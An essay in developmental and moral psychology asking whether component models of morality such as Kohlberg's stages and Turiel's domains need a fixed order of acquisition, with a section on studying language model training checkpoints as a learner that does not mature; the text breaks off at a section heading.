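# Is an Invariant Developmental Sequence Needed to Justify Component Models of Morality?

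## Component models of morality and the idea of a fixed order of acquisition

Psychologists who study moral development often interview young children about everyday rules. Suppose a four-year-old's preschool has rules against hitting and against eating with the fingers. An interviewer asks her whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. She answers that eating with the fingers would then be fine, but hitting would still be wrong because it hurts.

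Actual interviews are much like this one. Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, quote a five-year-old boy who rejected hitting even in a school where the authorities allowed it, because "hurting is not good". They also list table manners among the matters that children leave to rules and authorities. The online overview *Moral Development and Education* reproduces an interview with a four-year-old girl about two incidents at her preschool. She thought hitting hard would be wrong even without a rule, but being noisy would be all right if no rule forbade it.

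The child's different answers about hitting and messy eating are some evidence that separate parts of her mind handle harm and custom, but a single part could also produce them. She might rank all misdeeds on one scale of badness and let a teacher excuse only the mild ones, which would include messy eating but not hitting. An interviewer could check for this by asking about a very light pinch and a shocking breach of manners. If she uses one scale, she should let the teacher permit the pinch sooner than the breach. Even the opposite result would not establish that there are two parts, because she might, for instance, have learned from adults which rules they bend and which they never do.

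A component model of morality is a theory that divides moral thought into distinct parts. Such theories sort thoughts by kind and leave open whether the thoughts are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* warns that researchers sometimes move from classifying a judgment as moral to treating it as true. A person who thinks revenge is a duty everywhere, whatever the law permits, has made a moral judgment in this sense and may still be badly wrong.

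### Four models and their parts

The best-known stage theory is Lawrence Kohlberg's. In the 1950s Kohlberg, an American psychologist, put moral dilemmas to 72 boys in Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16. In the most famous one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife, after the druggist who discovered it has refused to lower the price. Kohlberg was mainly interested in the reasons the boys gave for their answers, which he sorted into six stages (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). At stage 1, stealing is wrong because it brings punishment. Stage 2 reasoning is about self-interest and fair deals. Stage 3 reasoning appeals to the good motives of a loving husband, and stage 4 reasoning to the need for laws that hold society together. People at stage 5 weigh laws against basic rights such as the right to life. Stage 6 rests on universal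 principles of justice, though Kohlberg later stopped scoring it, partly because researchers were not finding people who reasoned that way consistently. Each component of this model is a general way of reasoning that a person applies to promises and punishments as well as to theft, and later subordinates to a broader one.

Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, proposed a different division. Since the 1970s he and his collaborators have argued that children hold separate kinds of social knowledge, called domains, each with its own concepts and subject matter. The moral domain covers welfare, justice and rights. The conventional domain covers customs that help a group run smoothly, such as forms of address and dress, and the personal domain covers choices that are one's own business as long as nobody is harmed. To classify a judgment, researchers ask whether the act would still be wrong if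 an authority allowed it, or in another place or time, and why it is wrong. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, describe the domains as coexisting in the same child from early on. One situation can involve several domains. *Moral Development and Education* gives the example of a cinema queue, where lining up is a local custom but pushing in also treats others unfairly.

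James Rest asked what has to happen for someone to act morally. Suppose a pupil sees classmates tormenting a newcomer. To intervene, she has to notice that the newcomer is suffering and that she could do something about it (sensitivity), work out what she ought to do (judgment), want to do it more than she wants to stay popular (motivation), and have the nerve and persistence to go through with it (character). These four components are processes, and a failure in any one is enough to prevent the act. Kohlberg's interview measures only judgment. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) revised his account of judgment, replacing the six stages with three "schemas", general knowledge structures that people use to interpret a dilemma. It described development as a gradual shift in how often people use each schema. All three schemas belong to the judgment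 component.

In Moral Foundations Theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues propose another kind of component, the foundation, which is an inborn readiness to react to one recurrent problem of social life, such as protecting the young or holding a group together. The five foundations usually listed are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, evolution gives the moral mind its initial structure and culture then modifies it, so two societies can share the foundations and still have very different moralities. The reactions are fast and intuitive, and reasoning mostly comes afterwards. Graham (2013) defends this pluralism against "monists", who trace morality to a single source, and proposes explicit criteria for admitting a foundation. These include that the reaction should be common when people judge the conduct of third parties, automatic,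 widespread across cultures and plausibly explained by evolution.

These four models divide morality differently, so they can classify the same concern in different ways. Turiel assigns respect for authority mainly to convention, whereas Haidt and his colleagues count it as a moral foundation. This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "moral". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theorists accept that people care about authority, loyalty and purity, whether they call those concerns moral, conventional or something else. But whether the mind handles harm and authority by different means is a factual question that definitions can't settle. The models are also partly compatible. Kohlberg's stages could describe how Rest's judgment component changes over a lifetime, and the foundations could help to explain what people are sensitive to, so evidence for one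 model is not necessarily evidence against the others.

### Why psychologists cared about order

Kohlberg took his idea of a stage from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, along with a demanding set of criteria, of which Crain lists five. Stages must be qualitatively different ways of thinking, and each must form a coherent whole across many topics. They must come in an invariant sequence. Later stages must include the insights of earlier ones, which Piaget's followers call hierarchic integration. And the stages must be the same in all cultures.

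An invariant sequence is an order of acquisition that every individual follows without going back or skipping a step (for example, jumping from stage 2 to stage 4). People can move through it at different speeds and stop at different points, so someone who reaches stage 3 and stays there for life has still followed the sequence.

Universality is the further claim that the sequence is the same in every culture. Children in one country could all follow one order while children in another all followed a different one, and each order would be invariant within its country without being universal. Kohlberg claimed universality for forms of reasoning, so differences in belief between cultures did not worry him much. Crain illustrates this with two children, one raised to avoid fights and the other to answer insults. When they are small, both justify their opposite views by pointing to what gets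 punished. Much later, both may argue from what would happen to society if everybody did otherwise.

Kohlberg thought that people move through the stages of moral reasoning in a fixed order by thinking about moral problems and running into objections. Suppose a man holds that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it, which is stage 4 reasoning. A friend replies that Nazi Germany was a well-organised society. The man cannot answer this objection with stage 4 reasoning, and trying to answer it moves him some way towards stage 5. Kohlberg denied that parents and teachers instil the stages directly, and that the stages come from maturation, which is change caused by biological growth rather than learning.

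This account explains why a fixed order of acquisition seemed so valuable. Parents do not coordinate their teaching, and it is hard to imagine them all teaching six forms of reasoning in the same order. If children everywhere still passed through the same steps, the most likely explanation would be that each step builds on the one before. This would suggest that the stages are real features of moral thought and not just a psychologist's classification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes the underlying contrast as one between development from within and shaping from outside. Something develops when it changes of its own accord and keeps its identity, whereas outside pressure can replace one habit with a similar one.

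The order also ranked the stages from worse to better. If each later stage keeps what the earlier one got right and repairs what it got wrong, moving through the stages looks like progress, and a teacher can try to encourage it. Moshe Blatt, another of Kohlberg's students, ran classroom debates in which he encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class. Rest and colleagues kept the idea that higher is better, but they treated similarity across cultures as an empirical question rather than as part of the definition of a stage.

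### A learner that does not mature

This whole line of argument faces a difficulty because a child's brain grows while her parents correct her and she gains experience, and nobody can halt one of these processes to see what the others would do alone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, let researchers study a learner that has no biological growth.

A language model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pretraining, the first phase of learning, a computer runs the formula over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative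 natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct fragment, so a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The task includes no separate instruction about right and wrong, so whatever the model learns about morality in this phase comes from predicting sentences in which people praise, blame and make excuses. The number of weights normally stays the same throughout training, so the model has no counterpart to brain growth.

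Developers normally shuffle the text. A court judgment may come right after a nursery rhyme, and nobody has arranged the material from easy to hard as a school would. (Some developers change the mixture of sources late in pretraining, so the shuffling may hold within a phase and not across the entire run.)

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers can ask an early checkpoint and a much later one the same questions. This resembles retesting one child over several years, except that the early copy remains available and can be tested without being changed. Researchers can also repeat the run with a different training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. With ten seeds, for example, they can check whether one distinction appears before another in all ten runs.

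After pretraining, a language model mostly just continues text. In post-training, developers train it further towards answers they prefer, for instance by having it imitate sample replies or by rewarding replies that human raters or other models score highly. If a finished chatbot answers that hitting is wrong even when a teacher permits it, that answer may come from the pretraining text or from the developers' preferences. Comparing the chatbot with a checkpoint from before post-training helps to separate these two sources.

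Researchers can also study a language model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence, as well as its answers. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from those numbers. To look for Turiel's distinction, a researcher might record the activity for several hundred sentences about hitting, stealing, wearing pyjamas to school and calling a teacher by her first name. She labels each sentence "moral" or "conventional", trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. Many probes simply multiply each number by a fixed weight, add the results, and choose "moral" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the probe performs well on the unseen sentences, the activity contains information that separates the two groups. That information could be shallow, since the moral sentences may simply contain more violent verbs, and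 the language model may not use it when answering a question.

With learners this different, there are two questions about order. The first is whether a component model of human morality needs a fixed order of acquisition to be justified, or can rest on other evidence. The second is whether a language model can provide evidence for or against a model of human morality at all. A language model has no childhood and no maturing brain, but people who had both wrote most of the text it learns from. If moral distinctions appeared in a regular order during its training, the cause might be that some parts of morality depend on others, or merely that people write about some parts more often.

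## Deciding whether a component model depends on a fixed order

Whether a component model of morality needs a fixed order of acquisition depends on how its author uses the order. The author may make the order part of the model, in which case the model is wrong if people acquire the components in a different order. The author may instead use the order as evidence for components defined in another way, in which case failing to find the order weakens support for the model but doesn't refute it. The author may also not use order.

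### Where order comes into the four models

Kohlberg built the order into his theory. In *Moral Stages* (1983), written with Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer, he still listed invariant sequence and hierarchic integration among the requirements for a true, or "hard", stage. Stage 4 in this sense is a way of reasoning that absorbs and reorganises stage 3, not just a concern for law and social order, which a child might pick up at any age. If researchers found that half of all people reason about social order first and about loving motives years later, they could still sort interview answers into Kohlberg's categories, perhaps usefully, but the categories would no longer be stages as he defined them.

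In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), Turiel treats development as evidence for the domains, not as part of their definition. If a child's understanding of fairness and her understanding of custom change at different ages and in different ways, that is a reason to think they are separate kinds of knowledge. It is evidence that the two develop separately, not that development follows a single order across the domains. If every child had to reach a certain understanding of fairness before she could make progress with custom, domain theorists would have to explain how the two could still be separate. Turiel also described ordered levels within the conventional domain, but the domain could still be distinct even if he were wrong about those levels.

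Rest set out his four components in a handbook chapter called "Morality" (1983). Within a single situation, they occur in a rough order, since a pupil usually notices that a newcomer is suffering before she decides what to do about it. But children could develop the components in different orders. One child might be brave at five and perceptive only at fifteen, and another the reverse, and both would still need all four components to act well.

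Moral Foundations Theory, as presented in Graham's 2013 paper, also does not require the foundations to develop in a fixed order. Evidence that babies react to unkindness would help to show that the care foundation is inborn, but the theory does not depend on whether care develops before or after loyalty.

| Model | What makes the parts distinct | Use of a fixed order | If people followed no fixed order |
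|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's stages | Each is a way of reasoning that reorganises the one before | Part of the model | The stage theory would be false |
| Turiel's domains | Subject matter, and whether authority can change the judgment | Evidence, through separate courses of development | The domains might lose some support |
| Rest's four components | Each is a process that moral action requires | None | No effect |
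| Moral foundations | Each is an inborn reaction to a recurrent social problem | None | No effect |

Rest did use order elsewhere. He and his colleagues hold that adolescents and adults advance from upholding established rules to judging those rules by ideals that people can share and debate, and they remark that they see a sequence where Turiel sees separate domains. I think much of this conflict is only apparent, even though it looks like one that facts about order could settle. Rest seems to be right if people judge rules by ideals only after years of treating the rules as final, whereas Turiel seems to be right if four-year-olds already separate harm from custom.

 

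Rest's team studied people aged about twelve and older and asked how a society of strangers should organise itself, while Turiel's interviewers asked young children about hitting and table manners. Both could be right about the people and questions they studied.

### The argument from an order to a set of parts

Only Kohlberg's model requires a fixed order, but anyone could try to defend a division of morality by citing such an order. For two supposed parts, A and B, the defence would be as follows.

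1. People everywhere acquire A before B.
2. This order does not come from the way researchers defined or measured A and B.
3. Nor does it come from anything else that would put A first even if A and B were not separate parts.
4. So B probably builds on A.
5. If B builds on A, then A and B are separate parts of moral thought.
6. So a theory that divides moral thought into A and B is justified.

Longitudinal and cross-cultural studies have to settle whether people acquire A before B. Even if they do, the argument can fail at the third line, because a person with a single growing ability will pass easy items before hard ones. Suppose moral reasoning consisted entirely of keeping other people's points of view in mind, and the number a person could manage rose slowly through childhood. A small child could consider only the adult who might punish her. Later she could manage two parties at once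 and understand a deal, then think about a family or a circle of friends, and eventually about a society of strangers. An interviewer would record something very like Kohlberg's first four stages, in order, in every child, although only one ability had grown. A defender of Kohlberg might reply that a widening point of view is just what he meant by a stage. But then the stages are divisions of a single scale, which a psychologist could as reasonably divide into three or nine.

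Shared experience could also produce a fixed order. Children nearly everywhere deal with their parents before they deal with courts, so they would probably reason about punishment before law even if reasoning about punishment did not help them reason about law.

The fifth line is also doubtful. Children learn to count to ten before they learn to count to a hundred, and the later skill builds on the earlier one, but nobody concludes from this that small and large numbers belong to separate parts of the mind.

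So a fixed order is neither sufficient nor necessary to establish separate parts. Newborns can both see and hear, yet sight and hearing are different senses. Similarly, a girl might have one system for harm and another for custom, both working well by the age of two. She can't show either to an interviewer until she understands the question "Would it be all right if the teacher said so?" Once she does, she gives sensible answers about hitting and table manners in the same week. The two systems seem to arrive together because the interview requires a language skill that neither of them supplies.

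### How much an order should count

A fixed order may still be some evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how much:

P(order given separate components) / P(order given a rival explanation)

The numerator is the probability of seeing the order if the component model is true, and the denominator is its probability if the rival is true. A reader updates by multiplying her previous odds for the component model against the rival by this ratio. A ratio of 10 makes those odds ten times as high, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

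Suppose a psychologist tests a girl every year and finds that she acquires six forms of moral reasoning in the order he predicted. Six items can come in 720 orders, so a random order would match his prediction with probability 1/720. Suppose also that separate components, each building on the last, would produce this order with probability 0.9, allowing for some testing errors. The result is then 0.9 ÷ (1/720), or 648, times as probable if the components build on one another as it is if the order is random, and the psychologist may feel that he has nearly proved his theory.

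But hardly anyone believed that the order was random. The serious alternative is a single growing ability, with the six forms as items of rising difficulty. The predicted order also has a probability of 0.9 under this alternative, so the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. A reader who thought separate components half as likely as a single ability should still think so. Testing a hundred more girls would not help, because the ratios for independent cases multiply and the product would still be 1.

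The order would matter if the rival explanation, a single growing ability, made it less likely. Suppose the later form needs no more memory or vocabulary than the earlier one, involves no more people, and comes up as often in children's lives. The rival might then give the observed order a probability of only 0.3. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and odds of 1 to 2 would become 3 to 2.

Separate components develop in a particular order only if one builds on another or if they mature on a timetable. Six components that develop independently could appear in any of 720 orders, so a strict order would be evidence against a model that treats their development as independent.

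### Brainerd's objection

Besides the psychological explanations discussed so far, a fixed order can follow from definitions alone. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) argues this in criticising Piaget's stages of thinking. A later behaviour often consists of an earlier one plus something more, and Brainerd called this kind of order a measurement sequence. In his standard example, if multiplying means adding the same number repeatedly, a child who can multiply can add. Researchers who test a large school will find children who can do neither, children who can only add, and children who can do both. If a child seems to multiply without being able to add, they will have to conclude that one of the tests is wrong. On this view, valid tests can never show multiplication without addition, so finding this order is no evidence that the two skills belong to different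 stages of thinking.

This bears on the argument that parents could not have produced the same order everywhere without coordinating. Brainerd would reply that nobody anywhere learns to differentiate polynomials before learning to multiply, and that teachers don't need to coordinate for this to happen. Biological growth doesn't control the order either, since both skills are products of schooling.

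Brainerd also complained that Piaget's criteria for a stage overlap. Researchers would test both integration and invariant sequence by checking that the earlier behaviours come first. Consolidation means that each stage completes its own achievements while preparing for the next. Brainerd thought that any testable consequences of consolidation are also fixed orders, but among skills within one stage. A theory that meets all three criteria has therefore passed only one test. Kohlberg's criteria overlap in a similar way, because researchers would test invariant sequence, hierarchic integration and sameness across cultures by looking for one order in every population.

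Brainerd did not apply the objection to Kohlberg's stages. He set them aside as "primarily aesthetic", meaning that they work as a metaphor and do not refer to definite behaviour. The objection is still worth applying to them, one step at a time.

- From stage 1 to stage 2, the definitions leave the order open. A child could understand a fair swap between equals without ever having thought that punishment is what makes an act wrong.
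- The same goes for stages 2 and 3. A child might care about her mother's good intentions before she has any grasp of bargaining.
- Between stages 3 and 4 there is a closer connection, at least on the account that Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, give of it. Someone who judges by the expectations of her own group comes to see that everybody else is probably doing the same, and that this way of judging has limits. She then needs the point of view of a whole social system. If stage 4 means having made this discovery, it cannot come before stage 3.
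- Stage 5 looks most like multiplication. It involves weighing laws against basic rights, and a person can hardly do that without some idea of what laws are for, which is much of stage 4.

The objection is therefore weak against the early stages and fairly strong against the later ones. The more completely a later stage contains the earlier one, the stronger Kohlberg's claim of integration is, but the less we can learn from finding that the earlier stage came first. The scoring also matters a lot, because if scorers credit stage 4 only to answers that visibly go beyond stage 3, they have built part of the order into the results.

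### Replies to Brainerd

Several of the more than two dozen commentaries printed with Brainerd's article deal with measurement sequences. Joseph Scandura denied that multiplication contains addition, because a child can find 3 × 2 by drawing two rows of three and counting the pairs. Thomas Berndt made the same point about children who memorise their tables. Methods of solving problems can contain one another, but the problems themselves do not, so anyone who calls an order a measurement sequence is already assuming something about how children think.

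This seems to me the best of the replies, and it carries over to morality.

 A student may give a stage 5 answer about Heinz because she has learned at school that everyone has a right to life, without having passed through stage 4 on the way. (Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by training a language model on composite tasks whose parts they know.)

Other commentators showed that a familiar fact can easily be mistaken for a logical truth. Piaget found that children realise that reshaping a ball of clay leaves the amount of clay the same before they realise that it leaves the weight the same. Brainerd had treated this order as a measurement sequence because the weight test also requires a child to understand a pan balance. John Flavell answered that the order would probably appear even among children who were all thoroughly familiar with scales. Ellen Markman described how weight might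 have come first, since children can check their beliefs about weight on a scale but have no such check for amount. She admitted that her theory was false, but it was false as a matter of fact rather than logic, so the usual order could have been different.

In one study from Kurt Fischer's laboratory, preschool children managed a pretend story with three independent characters before they managed one with two. In another, children mastered a sorting task at practically the same time as a simpler task that it included. Results like these are good evidence for a theory that predicted them, because they are unlikely under the obvious rival explanation, that children master simpler things first. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is therefore small.

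Even where B does contain A, the definitions guarantee only that nobody has B without A. Berndt noted that a child might acquire both at once, which would count against a stage theory. Marcel Kinsbourne drew a comparison with children's height. Everyone is four feet tall before being five feet tall, but measuring children still shows when and how fast they grow. Kathleen Gibson added that a long delay between A and B needs an explanation, which might be an immature brain. Both replies are sound, but they justify only the study of timing, and Kinsbourne's example, height, has a fixed order but no separate parts.

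Two further replies suggest evidence that a measurement sequence could not supply. Ina Uzgiris proposed looking at whether A changes after B appears. If a later stage reorganises the earlier one, a person who reaches stage 4 should understand loyalty to friends differently, not just gain a new argument alongside the old one. Integration would then be a separate prediction after all. Albert Yonas and Lawrence Carleton suggested testing many tasks together. Even if the definitions guarantee the order on each task, they don't explain why a child would move up on all of them at about the same age, whereas a change in some common process would. Robert Siegler, who accepted Brainerd's point about order, was also struck by how often children made characteristic mistakes at the same ages on different tasks. This is a good test, but Fischer and Berndt both said that children usually acquire the skills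 of one Piagetian stage at quite different times, which would mean that Piaget's theory mostly fails it.

### When the tests create the order

Brainerd's answer to his commentators moved the argument to errors in testing. Some children pass a test without having the ability, and others have the ability and fail. If p is the proportion of children who have it, f the proportion of the rest who pass anyway, and m the proportion of those with the ability who fail, then

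proportion passing = p + (1 − p)f − pm

Suppose that abilities A and B are each present in half of a group of children. The test for A is a yes-or-no question. Every child with A answers correctly, as do 40% of those without it, by luck, so the proportion passing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The test for B asks for an explanation. No child without B can give one, and 20% of those with B are too shy or inarticulate to do so, so the proportion passing is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A researcher who sees these results will be tempted to report that A develops before B, though the two abilities are equally common.

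Something similar may have affected the findings on Kohlberg's highest stages. In his interview, people got credit only for reasoning they could put into words and defend. Rest and colleagues think this is one reason interviewers so rarely found stages 5 and 6. In their own questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, people rate and rank ready-made considerations, and such reasoning is detected more often.

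Brainerd concluded that no data could settle whether invariant sequences exist. Four years later, in *Continuing commentary* (1982), an exchange with Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont, he called Piaget's predictions of universal sequences "untestable". That goes too far, because researchers can use the same format for both tests, or swap the formats and see whether the order changes. They can also use measurement sequences, as Brainerd had noticed in his original article. If B contains A, any result in which a child passes B but fails A must be a testing error, so the number of such results helps show how common errors are.

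### Order in time and order of merit

Kohlberg also held that the later stages were better, which is a separate claim. Boom and colleagues distinguish an order in time from a hierarchical order, in which each stage is more adequate than the last, and they consider most studies of order in time irrelevant to whether the stages form a hierarchy. Either kind of order can occur without the other. Milk teeth come before adult teeth, but the two aren't ranked by how adequately they explain anything. The theory that the earth goes round the sun accounts for everything the ancient theory got right, but a schoolgirl can learn it without ever having believed the ancient one.

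To test the hierarchy directly, the researchers gave moral dilemmas, including Heinz's, to 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students. For each dilemma, participants sorted nine statements from simplistic to wise, whether or not they agreed with the action that all nine supported. The statements represented stages 1 to 5 and the steps in between. The researchers expected participants to recognise the faults of reasoning they had outgrown but to have trouble ranking statements above their own stage.

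The results fitted both expectations. Individuals' rankings varied a great deal, but Kohlberg's order described them best. People agreed most about the low-stage statements and least about the high-stage ones, and the point at which agreement broke down depended on how developed the group was. This dependence is evidence against the explanation that the high-stage statements were simply too alike for anyone to rank. The team had also kept the statements in each set roughly equal in length and checked that high-stage statements did not tend to have more complicated sentences.

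Still, each participant's ranking records only one moment, so it cannot show that she once reasoned at stage 2 and later at stage 3. She may have learned from teachers and newspapers which arguments educated people admire. The experiment supports Kohlberg's view that some moral reasons are more sophisticated than others. But even if the rankings reflect real insight into what is wrong with the simpler arguments, a single ability to recognise sophistication could have produced them.

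## Weighing the evidence for fixed orders in people

As Crain points out, most of Kohlberg's evidence for his sequence was cross-sectional, meaning that it came from interviewing people of different ages at about the same time. It showed the lowest stages mainly among the youngest children, but it could not show how any individual had reached a given stage. A twenty-year-old who reasons at stage 3, for example, may never have been at stage 2. Testing whether individuals follow a fixed order requires longitudinal studies, which interview the same people repeatedly over time.

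### Twenty years with the Chicago boys

The first two large longitudinal studies, published in 1969 and 1973, were a problem for Kohlberg. Both began with teenagers and retested them every three years. Most had stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to have skipped a stage and others had gone backwards. The best-known of those who went backwards were college students who had talked about law and rights at school but now talked as if right and wrong were a matter of taste, which sounded like stage 2. *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2021) emphasises that Kohlberg regarded even children as moral philosophers who could revise their own judgments. A student in a sceptical phase may be doing that, but an invariant sequence does not allow people to return to an earlier stage.

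Kohlberg responded by rewriting his scoring manual and, to some extent, his definitions of the stages. He already thought the first manual relied too much on what people concluded and too little on how they reasoned. He and his co-workers built the new one from interviews with seven boys in the original Chicago sample, whom they had retested every three or four years for twenty years. They then used it to score 51 other boys from the sample, all retested at least twice. Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and Lieberman published the results in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983). According to Crain, none of the 51 skipped a stage and about 6% showed signs of going back to an earlier one, which would be three boys. Four other longitudinal studies from the period gave similar results, though in two of them up to 15% of participants appeared to go back.

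Kohlberg's team rewrote the manual partly because of the reversals they had seen, so the low rate of reversals under the new manual is not an independent test of the theory. Scoring boys whose interviews had not shaped the manual helps, but these boys came from the same sample as some of the troublesome cases.

The new manual also placed the higher stages at later ages. Stage 4 had been the most common stage by age 16 under the old scoring. Under the new scoring, it became the most common only when the boys had reached their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 first appeared in their mid-twenties.

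Some reversals would appear even if everyone followed the sequence, because scorers make mistakes and people have bad days. Colby and her colleagues estimated this error by interviewing people twice within a short time. Drops were more common between those two interviews than over the years of the main study, so they attributed the long-term reversals to error. This comparison slightly favors the theory, because only a large error would make a boy who has advanced over four years appear to have fallen back, while a small error can make someone who has not changed in a month appear to fall.

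The sample was also small and entirely male. Even if one boy in seventeen skipped a stage, a group of 51 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The interviews were three or four years apart, so a boy could slip back and recover between them without anybody noticing. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that people acquire these forms of reasoning in just any order.

### The sequence in other cultures

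John Snarey's *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development* (1985) reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries that had used Kohlberg's interview. He found few skipped stages or reversals, and the early stages appeared nearly everywhere. Stage 5 was rare overall and absent from the traditional village societies in the review. Snarey thought Kohlberg's scoring manual failed to recognise some principled reasoning, such as Israeli kibbutz members' arguments from collective solidarity.

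Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981), in *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning*, interviewed twelve men in one such village, a Kipsigis farming community in western Kenya. Six were leaders whom neighbours often asked to help settle disputes, and each was paired with a man of similar age, schooling, religion and wealth. The researchers told each man that he would hear cases like those at a village meeting, including a version of the Heinz story. The men reasoned mostly at stages 2 and 3. Only four, three of them leaders, used any stage 4 reasoning, and nobody used stage 5. The leader scored higher in five of the six pairs.

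So the scale seems to measure something the villagers themselves valued. The leaders scored higher because they more often considered the good of the whole community, though they took much the same sides as the other men (four in each group thought stealing the drug was right). But village meetings are meant to reconcile neighbours who will go on living side by side, and abstract principles of justice are less useful there. Edwards had argued earlier that the upper stages correspond to ways of resolving conflict in complex societies, which would explain why they are missing here. Scoring the interviews also required local knowledge. When a man said that a father "must educate" his son, he meant that the father must pay the school fees, and a scorer who took it as a remark about moral guidance might have chosen a different stage.

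The absence of stage 5 also limits what any study in such a village could show about order, since it can't test whether people reach that stage in order if nobody reaches it. Outside large modern societies, the evidence for a universal sequence mostly concerns stages 1 to 3 or 4. This is less of a problem for Kohlberg than it may seem, because his definitions already guarantee the order of the later steps but not of the early ones.

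In *Moral Judgment Development across Cultures* (2007), Gibbs, Basinger, Grime and Snarey reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries. Instead of the dilemmas, these studies used a questionnaire about why it is important to keep promises, tell the truth or save a life. Children and adolescents in very different countries moved from reasoning about power and bargains towards reasoning about relationships and society. In *Developmental Trajectories in Moral Reasoning across the Life Span* (1997), Armon and Dawson reinterviewed people from early childhood to old age over more than a decade. Some adults kept advancing, and those with more education tended to get further.

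These researchers mostly agree about the direction of moral development, but they divide it differently. Kohlberg proposed six stages and later scored five. Gibbs uses four, and regards the first two as immature and stages 3 and 4 as already mature. Rest uses three schemas. If a fixed order revealed the real parts of moral thought, researchers who accept roughly the same order should agree more about how many parts there are.

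Some evidence also directly supports the rival explanation, that one widening ability to take other people's points of view produces the whole sequence. Crain reports evidence that children reach stage 2 only after making equivalent progress in logical and social thinking outside morality. Kohlberg welcomed such findings because he thought the moral stages depended on such advances. But if the advances in perspective-taking already come in a fixed order, the moral stages may get their order from them.

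### A failed replication

Rest's questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, can also be used to look for Kohlberg's stages, because each consideration that people rate belongs to one of them. In 1978 Davison, Robbins and Swanson reported that the ratings fitted Kohlberg's order. However, the oldest group in their data consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students of moral philosophy, who might favour high-stage considerations because of their vocation rather than their age.

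Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated the analysis with a more ordinary sample of 234 people, with 78 in each of three age groups (13 to 16, 17 to 19, and 20 or over). Most of the oldest group were graduate students of education. If the stages lie along one line of development, people's scores on neighbouring stages should correlate strongly and their scores on distant stages weakly. Some of the correlations fit this pattern, including the highest, which was 0.63 between stages 3 and 4. But stage 6 correlated less with its neighbour, the upper half of stage 5 (0.30), than with stage 2, the stage furthest from it (0.34).

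Two further analyses gave less support for a fixed order. When the researchers placed the stages on a single scale, the stages did not fall in Kohlberg's order. They also placed each person on this scale. The average position should have risen with age, but it was 0.03 for the youngest group and 0.02 for the oldest.

Hofmann and colleagues blamed the questionnaire rather than Kohlberg's theory. They may well be right, since a person can be impressed by a consideration without being able to reason with it. But if the questionnaire is at fault, Kohlberg's defenders cannot count the 1978 result in his favour either.

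### From steps to shifting proportions

Rest's group kept using the questionnaire but gave up the staircase model of development. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) took their new model from Robert Siegler, who had studied children's thinking. Siegler concluded that a child usually has several ways of approaching a problem at once, relies more on the better ones as she grows, and occasionally adds a new one. He compared this to a series of overlapping waves.

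Kohlberg's own data can look like waves. A textbook graph of the Chicago results, Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, plots the share of boys at each stage. Stages 1 and 2 fall sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rises and then falls, and stage 4 rises throughout. On its own, the graph does not favour the wave model, because boys who each moved through the stages in order, but at different speeds, would produce the same curves. The mix of stages within each person is more informative. Crain reports that Kohlberg's team found people reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. He considers this fairly consistent, but it also means that about a third of a typical person's reasoning was at some other stage.

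Suppose a girl of sixteen bases 50% of her moral judgments on the personal interests of those involved, 40% on maintaining established rules and 10% on ideals that people can share and debate. At thirty, the figures are 15%, 40% and 45%. She has developed, but there was no single moment when she left one stage and entered the next. If the share based on ideals falls to 42% the following year, a strict stage theorist has to decide whether she has regressed, whereas Rest's group can regard the change as ordinary fluctuation.

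Rest and colleagues had other reasons for the change. Kohlberg had spent his last decade trying to remove content from the scoring, so that scorers would register only the structure of an argument. Rest's group thought a good measure should meet several standards, such as responding to moral education and predicting professional decisions, rather than simply maximise stepwise progress over time. They also distrusted interviews as a record of how people think, remarking that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls and Carol Gilligan's like feminists.

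Rest and colleagues have substantial evidence for development. They report that a dozen studies of 755 liberal arts students found an average gain of 0.8 standard deviations between the first and last years of college, and that a ten-year study also found gains among people who did not go to college. But level of education accounted for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores in large mixed samples, so schooling may be responsible for much of the trend. A rising average also provides little evidence about whether anyone had to master one schema before the next. The revised theory fits the data better than the staircase model did, but it is harder to refute because it now allows individuals to go backwards.

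### When children separate morality from convention

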